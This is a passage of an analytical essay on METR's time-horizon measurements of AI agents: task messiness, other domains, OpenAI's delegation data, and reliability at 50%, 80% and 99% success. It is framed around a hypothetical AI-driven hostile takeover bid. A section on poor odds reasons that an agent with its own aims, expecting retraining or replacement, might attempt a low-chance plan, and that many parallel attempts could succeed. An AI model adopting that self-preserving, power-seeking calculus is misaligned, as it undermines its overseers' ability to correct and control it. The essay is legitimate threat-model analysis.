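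The result is still some evidence that progress doesn't depend on tidy tasks. If it did, we might expect at least some slowdown in the messier half, and there wasn't one. Kwa and colleagues also noticed large improvements on tasks that involved defeating an opposing strategy, though they had only a few of these. They found little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule out meaningfully slower trends on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs, which is closer to their tasks than a hostile takeover is.

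### What METR has measured since

The 2025 analysis covered models that are now far behind the best. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR still referred readers to that analysis for the effect of messiness, and warned that its data were insufficient for some analyses of subsets of tasks. In March, METR (2026) pointed out that tasks in the enlarged suite differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so a horizon depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. Messiness may therefore explain some of the drop in a model's success rate on long tasks.

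METR's November 2026 update tested messier work more directly by adding tasks that require judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

So the difference in level has remained despite a large increase in horizons, at least on these two tasks. One round of results can't show whether models are catching up. The tasks also test judgment more than the other messiness factors. For example, designing a test doesn't involve a rival who exploits mistakes.

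The way developers train models gives a reason to expect the trends to diverge. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers may therefore be improving models fastest on the kind of task METR finds easiest to score.

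Suppose horizons on messy work are now a tenth of those on tidy work, and double every 262 days instead of every 131. After two years, the tidy horizon would grow almost fiftyfold and the messy one about sevenfold, widening the gap from a factor of 10 to about 70. Forecasts that assume messy work trails tidy work by a fixed delay would then be too early, by a growing margin. If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over well enough, the gap would stay near 10. To tell which is happening, METR would need to give comparable judgment tasks to several generations of models, as it has done with software tasks.

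## Do horizons hold up in other fields and in real work?

Researchers run the same public benchmarks on each new model, so many fields outside software already have comparable results for several generations of models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) converted such results into time horizons to see whether software was a special case.

### Similar growth from very different levels

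The conversion was rough. Few of the nine benchmarks had timed human attempts, so the researchers estimated task lengths from recorded demonstrations, exam time limits or, for one set of mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa's own times. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks. METR considers each result fairly noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

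In early 2025, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's tasks fell in the middle of this group. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent operates desktop programs or websites, were growing about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter. At four months per doubling, that gap is about two years of progress.

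A single weak skill can cause much of such a gap. On OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, more than 75% of the failed attempts that its developers sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks, even though the agents had often planned the steps correctly. According to the research group Epoch AI, people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. A plan that needs many skills can therefore fail because of the skill with the shortest horizon. Alder's agent might value Birch perfectly and still lose the bid because it negotiates badly.

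Progress was slowest in self-driving. The researchers counted an hour of driving without a human taking over as success at an hour-long task, and on that measure the horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. Only this part of the comparison used real-world data, from roads shared with other drivers. But the data cover only Tesla, which METR thinks is probably far behind Waymo, and drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well.

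For some benchmarks, a horizon made little sense because longer tasks were hardly any harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall to half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, the researchers ran a small model on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video matters for the answer. They again found little or no link between length and success. They suspect that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, price didn't work as a substitute for length, since o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

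The comparison is better evidence that horizons grow at similar rates across fields than that they have reached similar lengths. Even the evidence on growth comes from a narrow set of fields. METR notes that people may build benchmarks mostly where they expect progress soon, and that its sample had almost nothing on the main skills of managers or nurses. Epoch AI found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

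### METR's own code changes

Kwa and colleagues ran a more direct check in software. They took five problems that METR's staff had recently needed to fix in their own code, split one in two, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Nobody had chosen the problems for being easy to score. The code's maintainers graded each solution as they would a colleague's, giving 0 to work that needed a fundamental rewrite, 0.25 to work that needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 to acceptable work with small flaws, and 1 to work they could accept as it stood. METR also paid outside contractors to try some of the same problems.

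| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time (score) | o1's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes (1) | 0.875 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes (0.25) | 0 |
| Split problem, first part | 235 minutes | none recorded | 0 |
| Split problem, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (1) | 0.85 |
| Fifth problem | 20 minutes | none recorded | 0 |
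| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes (0.75) | 0 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At the time, o1 had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes, so judged by the maintainers' times, it should have handled nearly all the five-minute jobs. It did well on two of them but never added the comments to the ten files, and neither did the other models in about 30 attempts between them. Judged by the contractors' times, every job with a recorded time took more than an hour, so a mixed record is about what we would expect. This supports METR's advice to read its task lengths as the time an outsider would need. But the contractors' difficulty was often unfamiliar tools, while the models knew the tools and struggled with the larger context of a real project.

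The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the insiders, but their extra time varied much less, from 64 to 93 minutes across the four jobs. If an outsider mostly needs a fixed amount of time to get to know the project, the correction is enormous for a five-minute job and small for a 12-hour one. Dividing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 5 to 18, which gives 40 minutes to 2 hours 24 minutes, would then understate what it could do in an insider's hours. Four jobs can't settle this, particularly as one contractor's solution still needed changes. Being an outsider would probably also be a bigger disadvantage in a hostile takeover, because Birch's directors know their company as well as METR's maintainers know their code, and they won't explain it to Alder.

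A second check is to change the scoring. According to METR's page of current figures, its follow-up work found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring covers the whole result and not only what a program can test. New code can give the right output and still be something a maintainer is unwilling to build on. Judging this also takes knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues had several people grade the same solutions to METR's internal problems, the maintainers' scores agreed closely (correlations of 88–91%), but the contractors' agreed much less (50–60%).

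A third check supports fast growth. On SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark built from open-source projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Part of the difference probably comes from errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The estimators assumed engineers who already knew the code somewhat, and they underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest tasks. This made weak models look weaker than they were and exaggerated the growth.

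### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies now have a much larger record of real work, because their own researchers delegate so much of it to agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described how often OpenAI's agents succeed, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on November 18. According to EconoTimes' summary of the November figures, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

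These lengths are estimates, not measurements, of how long a person would take. In September, OpenAI explained that an AI classifier had judged whether each task succeeded, and that the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed. If it still excludes uncertain outcomes, the figures are probably least informative about the messiest work, where success is hard to establish.

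Human help made a large difference. In the six months before the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on unaided tasks of less than a day. An agent working against the people around it could not count on them to correct its mistakes.

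The figures also depend on what researchers choose to delegate. If they keep the jobs they expect agents to fail, the success rate overstates how well agents would do across all their work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise since March. The effect could be large. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users. A researcher who switched from delegating equal numbers of each to delegating three monitoring jobs for every coding job would see success rise from 52% to about 66%, with no change in the agents. Delegation choices can also lower the success rate, because researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder jobs of the same length.

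Between January and August, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this division of labour to last. He thinks people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that essential work remains between the tasks and is hard to formalise. Someone planning a takeover bid would presumably spend much of their time on such work.

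### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses these workplace data to argue that extrapolations of METR's plot badly overstate what AI can do. Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate, taking Google's internal horizon from data the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the models the companies actually used, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. When the comparison uses the best models available on September 1 instead, the ratios are 133 and 177. The benchmark-based horizon in that second comparison is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

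Naam blames the need for automatic scoring, which pushes benchmark makers towards clear-cut tasks. Naam says METR understands this problem and is working on it, most recently in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If so, no fixed correction could reconcile the internal horizon with the forecasts.

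One objection is that nobody measured the 26.7 hours. Naam estimated it by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to METR horizons. The estimate is also well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. A rough check can start from Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February. At METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days, the best models would have reached three to four hours by September. That is still 15 to 20 times OpenAI's internal figure, but much less than the 133 times implied by Naam's estimate.

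Some delegated tasks may also be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to get results from an idea that doesn't work, whereas METR made sure that a person could do each of its tasks. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the delegated tasks. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If each doubling of length halves the odds, the 80% horizon would fall by 75%, and the 50% horizon by only about 30%. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

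The comparison lacks a human success rate for the same work. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half for their contractors, whom they paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early. The result shows how far a measured horizon can fall for reasons other than ability.

Whether impossible tasks should count depends on what we want to know. If the question is whether an agent can replace a researcher, we should leave them out, since the researcher would fail too. But we should include them when estimating how likely a hostile plan is to work, because an agent may well choose a plan that nobody could carry out.

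The companies may also differ. Naam considers whether Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and criticises it for not publishing comparable data. Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research work that its model Claude leads, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. That share isn't a success rate, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents have longer horizons. A lead at Anthropic also wouldn't explain the 33-fold gap for OpenAI's models.

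### The case for transfer in the same data

Naam's result depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. We can do a rough version of METR's calculation with OpenAI's two length bands by placing each band at its geometric midpoint. The last two rows below come from that calculation, not from OpenAI.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
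| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 131-day doubling on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% figures lie far below the two bands, so small changes in the results shift them a lot. If agents had finished 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 26 minutes. Still, the figures are close to the 12 minutes that follow from Naam's ratios, and they fit Naam's claim that progress at 80% has been slow. The same pattern could arise if agents remain unreliable on short jobs, or if a fixed share of tasks is impossible, which would hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents became.

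Differences in context could explain part of the gap in level. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who already knows the project, we need to convert them before comparing them with METR's. METR's contractors needed an extra 64 to 93 minutes, so an outsider like them would take 76 to 105 minutes on a job that takes an insider 12. That alone would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about four- or fivefold, and if 15% of tasks were impossible, that could account for most of the rest. Neither correction was measured at OpenAI, but both are plausible in size. At the 50% success rate, the same fixed cost would explain less, because it would raise the workplace horizon only to between three and four hours, still well short of 16.

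If the gap stayed constant, it would only delay forecasts, as a constant penalty for messiness would. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's recent rate. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving o1's horizon delays the forecast of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Benjamin Todd accepts that most valuable work is ill-defined and depends on context. He notes that even getting a shelf put up involves choosing a design, hiring someone and checking the result. But he takes the horizon trend as a sign that AI will soon get better at such work.

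Some evidence also suggests that agents' skills matter outside benchmarks. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. People also directed the agents and caught their errors, and a researcher whose agent fails half the time can run it again.

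The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide to how useful agents are in a laboratory, and the workplace data suggest that it is growing there nearly as fast as on benchmarks. The slow growth of the 80% horizon is more relevant to a bid that Alder can make only once.

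## What if a plan gets only one attempt?

A researcher can rerun an agent that fails half the time, but Alder's managers can't if a failed bid would leave the company without money or willing lenders. They would want to know how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops below, say, 99%. METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80%. Estimating a 99% horizon from those requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer, and reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

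### Why METR measures success at 50%

METR made 50% its main threshold because it is the easiest success rate to estimate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of the same length, one of which is broken and impossible to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would then fail about 50.5 tasks on average instead of 50, while an agent with a true rate of 99% would fail about 2 instead of 1.

A 50% success rate can also be useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer can run an agent's code, see it crash, and ask for another version. But METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. Much of a hostile takeover also requires high reliability and involves errors that are hard to detect.

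Also, few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and an agent can usually test and repair its work before submitting it. The 50% horizon is therefore based on attempts that allow some second chances, and it would presumably be shorter if every error counted.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest assumption about longer tasks comes from Toby Ord of the University of Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Suppose an agent has the same small chance, r, of failing in each minute of human time. Its chance of getting through t minutes is then (1 − r)^t, which is very close to e^(−rt). By definition, this equals one half when t is the 50% horizon, T50. So r = ln 2/T50, and the chance of completing a task of length t is

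S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, measured in the time the work would take a human. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 5.6% chance of failing in each human-hour of work, no matter how much it has already completed.

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that completes one-day tasks half the time can't match that rate on two-day tasks by doing two one-day tasks in a row.

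The same formula gives the horizon at any success rate p as T50 × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten. If the horizon doubles every seven months, Ord calculates that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If it doubles every 131 days, the delay would be a little over two years.

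Progress also looks different when the length of the plan is fixed. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two programmers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch, while the other wants the agent to handle the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Task length can grow without limit, but the success rate over a fixed stretch can't exceed 100%. Someone with a particular plan is closer to the first programmer. Under Ord's model, doubling a 12-hour horizon cuts the chance of failing at a one-hour job from 5.6% to 2.8%.

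Fogelson and colleagues also estimate that, if each small piece of a model's output has an independent chance of being wrong, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. But horizons have doubled about every four months, and training compute has grown far less than 90-fold in that time. Agents must therefore be improving in ways this estimate leaves out, perhaps by noticing and fixing more of their mistakes.

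In 2025, Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's figure was 15. It did much worse on later models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, would put the 80% horizon at 1 hour 33 minutes.

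### Failure rates that fall as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) re-analysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the failure rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour.

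Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models failed less at every length, but k did not clearly move towards the human value. Because of these results, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

Suppose a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours but differ in k. On a task of 167 hours, or one working month, the Weibull curve gives the person a 16% chance of success and the agent, with a k of 0.6, a 3% chance. The person would fail more often than the agent on very short tasks. Ord noticed in 2025 that human success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts, and suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

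However, a falling failure rate may only mean that some tasks are easier than others. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 40 hours on easy tasks and 4 hours on hard ones, and the suite contains equal numbers of each. At a length of 8 hours, it completes 87% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. If the same constant rate applied to every task, 56% at 8 hours would imply 31% at 16 hours. The agent completes 41% instead, because most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord pointed out this effect, and also that mixing people of different ability could explain the human curve.

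This distinction matters for a single plan. If agents become more reliable as they work, Alder's agent is safer once it has got through the first week of the bid. If the curve only reflects a mixture of tasks, Alder's managers learn something from the first week about how hard the bid is, but a hard bid stays just as risky.

A few failures on very short tasks also affect the comparison. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on such tasks as successes, the 50% horizon was 9 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over 2 hours. Ord's original model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes from that 50% horizon, so the altered data are much closer to the model than the real data are. But Alder's managers can't ignore failures on easy work, because a long plan contains many easy steps.

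### Three curves for one model

Opus 4.6 shows how much the choice of curve matters. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026, and the same analysis implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. All three curves below pass through the 50% figure. The constant-rate curve can't also match the 80% figure, but the logistic curve and the Weibull curve (with k = 0.49) do.

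| | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Logistic (METR's curve) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 7 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 90% horizon | 1 hour 49 minutes | 15 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 51 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Chance of completing a 167-hour task | 0.006% | 8% | 17% |

Under Ord's constant-rate model, the agent is much more reliable on short tasks than under the logistic curve, but its chance of completing a month-long task is only about 1 in 16,000, compared with roughly 1 in 6. The logistic curve gives the higher figure because its failure rate falls as the task goes on. On that curve, an agent that has got through the first 12 hours of a 24-hour task has an 80% chance of finishing, compared with 50% under Ord's model.

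The 99% horizon is also very sensitive to the 80% figure. Some of METR's alternative analyses doubled Opus 4.6's 80% horizon. Doubling it while keeping the 50% horizon the same raises the logistic curve's 99% horizon tenfold, from 19 seconds to just over 3 minutes.

Horizons have grown since then. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the strongest models can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. If we take that as a 50% horizon of 40 hours and keep the slope measured for Opus 4.6, the logistic curve gives a 30% chance of completing a month-long task, and a constant failure rate gives 6%. These estimates are much closer together than the earlier ones. But the 99% horizon is about one minute under the logistic curve and 35 minutes under a constant failure rate, which is still more than a 30-fold difference.

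### Why the data can't settle the question

The logistic and Weibull curves fit almost equally well. In Hamilton's first comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. METR also used both curves to predict results on task families left out of the fit, and the two did similarly well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems a more plausible account of how attempts fail. He reports that when each curve is fitted separately to the data, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. He therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

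More data could help, but METR estimates in its January note that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. A standard calculation gives a number similar to METR's estimate, since an agent with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row. A perfect score would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was higher.

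The tasks would have to vary, because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that defeats an agent in real use. The share that are broken, unfair or wrongly scored would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no agent could pass more than 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero. Most of the tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says that such tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000.

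METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. If that is right, we can forecast how fast 99% horizons will grow without knowing their current level. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, so METR's expectation may not hold for real work.

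### What an 80% chance means for a particular plan

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical re-analysis posted on LessWrong, separates two meanings of an 80% success rate. It can be the agent's success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length, or its expected success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length. When the first is 80%, the second is lower, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average more than unusually easy ones raise it. Tasks that take people equally long varied widely in how hard they were for AI. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

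One of the strongest models at the time had an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for a random one. METR's published figure was 42 minutes. A METR researcher replied that its method is closer to measuring success on a random task, because it fits the curve to all the tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They calculated horizons only from tasks with timed human attempts, and suspected that errors in the other tasks' estimated lengths had made the variation look larger. The true gap between the two horizons is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

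If Alder's managers know only how long the bid would take a skilled team, they should use the lower figure, because the bid may turn out to be unusually hard. But planners can also choose their plans. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A planner that could recognise the tasks it always completes and build a plan only from them would be far more reliable than its 50% horizon suggests.

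### Second chances

So far, we have assumed that one failure ends the attempt. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success. Without retries, the whole plan succeeds 35% of the time. If the agent can retry each failed stage once, again with a 90% chance of success, each stage succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan succeeds 90% of the time.

A plan that gets only one attempt may still be within reach of an agent that often makes mistakes, mainly because most of its stages may allow corrections even though the whole plan can't be repeated. People rely on corrections too. METR mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At that rate, someone who had to complete 100 trivial steps in a row without correcting any mistakes would succeed only 37% to 61% of the time.

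A retry helps much less if the agent fails for the same reason again. In METR's split of tasks near GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%. One retry would raise this to 58%, compared with 75% if all failures were due to chance. More retries could never raise it past 67%, because of the third that GPT-5 always fails.

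Suppose that half of the 10% failure rate at each stage of the ten-stage plan comes from problems the agent can never solve. One retry per stage raises the plan's chance of success from 35% to 58%, and unlimited retries raise it to only 60%. A different model, or a person with other skills, might solve some of those problems, so a mixed team could gain more from retries than several copies of one agent.

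The agent also has to notice that a stage has failed. Models in METR's tests often couldn't do this without an easy way to check their work. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the plan succeeds about 57% of the time, even when every retry has an independent 90% chance of succeeding. In Alder's bid, for example, a banker who privately decides not to lend may still sound encouraging for weeks.

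Dividing a plan among several agents can make it less likely to succeed if failure rates fall as a task goes on. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that each fresh agent starts again at the high failure rate of a new task, so a single agent that retries does better. With a k of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon, one agent has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, while two agents that each do half have a 40% chance of both succeeding. This calculation assumes that agents themselves become more reliable as they work. If the falling rate comes from mixing easy and hard tasks instead, handing over halfway doesn't lower the chance of success in this way.

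### Attempts at poor odds

An attempt can be worthwhile with less than a 99% chance of success. Suppose a successful bid would gain Alder $200 million and a failed one would cost it $20 million. On average, the bid makes money if its chance of success is above 20/220, or about 9%. If Alder were worth $800 million and failure would bankrupt it, the chance would have to be above 80%.

The same calculation applies to an AI agent with aims of its own. If the agent expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon, it may have little to lose from a failed attempt, and a small chance of success could be enough reason to try. An agent that expected to stay in use would have a reason to wait, since its successors or its own upgraded tools might make success much more likely. An agent could also overestimate its chances and attempt a plan that could not work.

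Low reliability is therefore better evidence that a particular attempt would fail than that no agent will try. Many attempts could also make a success likely even if each one would probably fail. If 100 agents each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Copies of the same model are unlikely to be that independent, since they tend to fail at the same tasks. Early failures might also alert the people whom later attempts would have to get past.

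## What does duration leave out about how a plan is built?

Plotting success against task length groups together tasks that take a skilled person equally long, even though they can consist of very different steps.

Suppose a clerk at Alder spends eight hours calculating the average cost of the company's steel after each of 480 purchases and sales, taking one minute for each. Every calculation is easy but needs the result of the one before. Alder's finance director also spends eight hours making and carrying out six decisions about the bid, such as which bank to ask for a loan, whether to buy some of Birch's shares quietly, and when to announce. Each decision has three options, and each choice affects what the later ones can achieve.

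| Feature | Meaning | Steel ledger | Bid decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human time | how long a skilled person takes | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Dependence | whether a step needs the result of an earlier one | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout |
| Depth | number of steps in the longest dependent chain | 480 | 6 |
| Branching | number of options at each step | 1 | 3 |
| Dead ends | situations from which no action leads to the goal | None | Some: every bank has refused |
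| Irreversible steps | actions that remove earlier options | None: the clerk can correct any line | Some: the announcement |

METR considers whether steps depend on each other when deciding what counts as one task. If the clerk had to check 480 unrelated contracts instead, METR would presumably count that as a one-minute task done 480 times, as with its thousand one-hour mathematics problems. The ledger counts as one long task because line 300 requires the result of line 299. The rule therefore excludes collections of short, unrelated tasks, but it doesn't distinguish the ledger from the director's decisions.

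Depth alone is a poor measure of difficulty, since the ledger is 80 times as deep as the decisions. Six decisions with three options each allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Suppose only one of them wins the company. If the director found out at once that a choice was wrong and could undo it, 18 tries would always be enough. If the director learned of mistakes only at the end but could start again, it might take 729 attempts. If the director had only one attempt and chose at random, the chance of success would be 1 in 729, even though the plan has the same number of steps and options in all three cases.

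### What planning theory proves

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, analysed how hard it is to solve a very simple kind of planning problem. The world is a list of conditions that are each true or false, such as "the bank has agreed to lend". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. The planner knows the whole starting situation, and every action works as described. The question is whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal.

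Bylander proved that this question is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and researchers generally believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. Part of the reason is that, in the worst case, the length of the shortest plan grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The number of possible situations also grows exponentially, and thirty conditions allow more than a billion.

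But short plans can be hard to find too. Suppose actions can make conditions true but never false, so every change is permanent. A plan then never needs more steps than there are conditions. Finding one is still NP-complete, because one permanent change can block another action. This means that no known method is fast in every case. Bylander's proof uses a series of choices between two options, where each option rules out the other and the goal depends on the whole combination. With 30 such choices, the plan is short but there are more than a billion combinations. The director's six decisions are a small version of this problem.

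Other planning problems are easy. If each action has a single effect and no action requires a condition to be false, the planner can first make useful conditions true and then remove the unwanted ones. Bylander's example is rearranging stacks of blocks, where the planner can always take every stack apart and build the new ones from the table up. Some cases have still not been classified as easy or hard. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) were working on one of them in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, more than 30 years after Bylander's work.

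Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, point out that the usual analysis puts very different problems in the same class. Some are hard because they need very long plans made of simple actions, and others because they need short plans made of powerful ones. To separate the two, they count plan length as part of the problem's size, so that a long plan no longer makes a problem look hard. Planning with simple actions then drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, which leaves some difficulty that plan length can't explain.

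These results concern the worst case, and they apply to human planners as much as to AI. Bylander mentions a separate result that, under certain assumptions, most planning problems of this kind have efficient solutions, and Bäckström and Jonsson note that many planning programs do well on the usual test problems. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether Alder's bid would be hard for an AI, but it does show that a plan's length doesn't always match how hard the plan is to find.

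### Making tasks longer on purpose

Experiments can separate planning from execution by giving the model the plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the smaller models in this test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

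The models also became less accurate at each step as the task went on, partly because of their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of previous turns, models made more errors afterwards. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Hamilton found the opposite trend in METR's data, where the failure rate fell. In this experiment every step was the same kind of work, so no mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the rate appear to fall. This gives some support to the view that such a mixture explains METR's pattern, although the models here also could not correct a wrong total.

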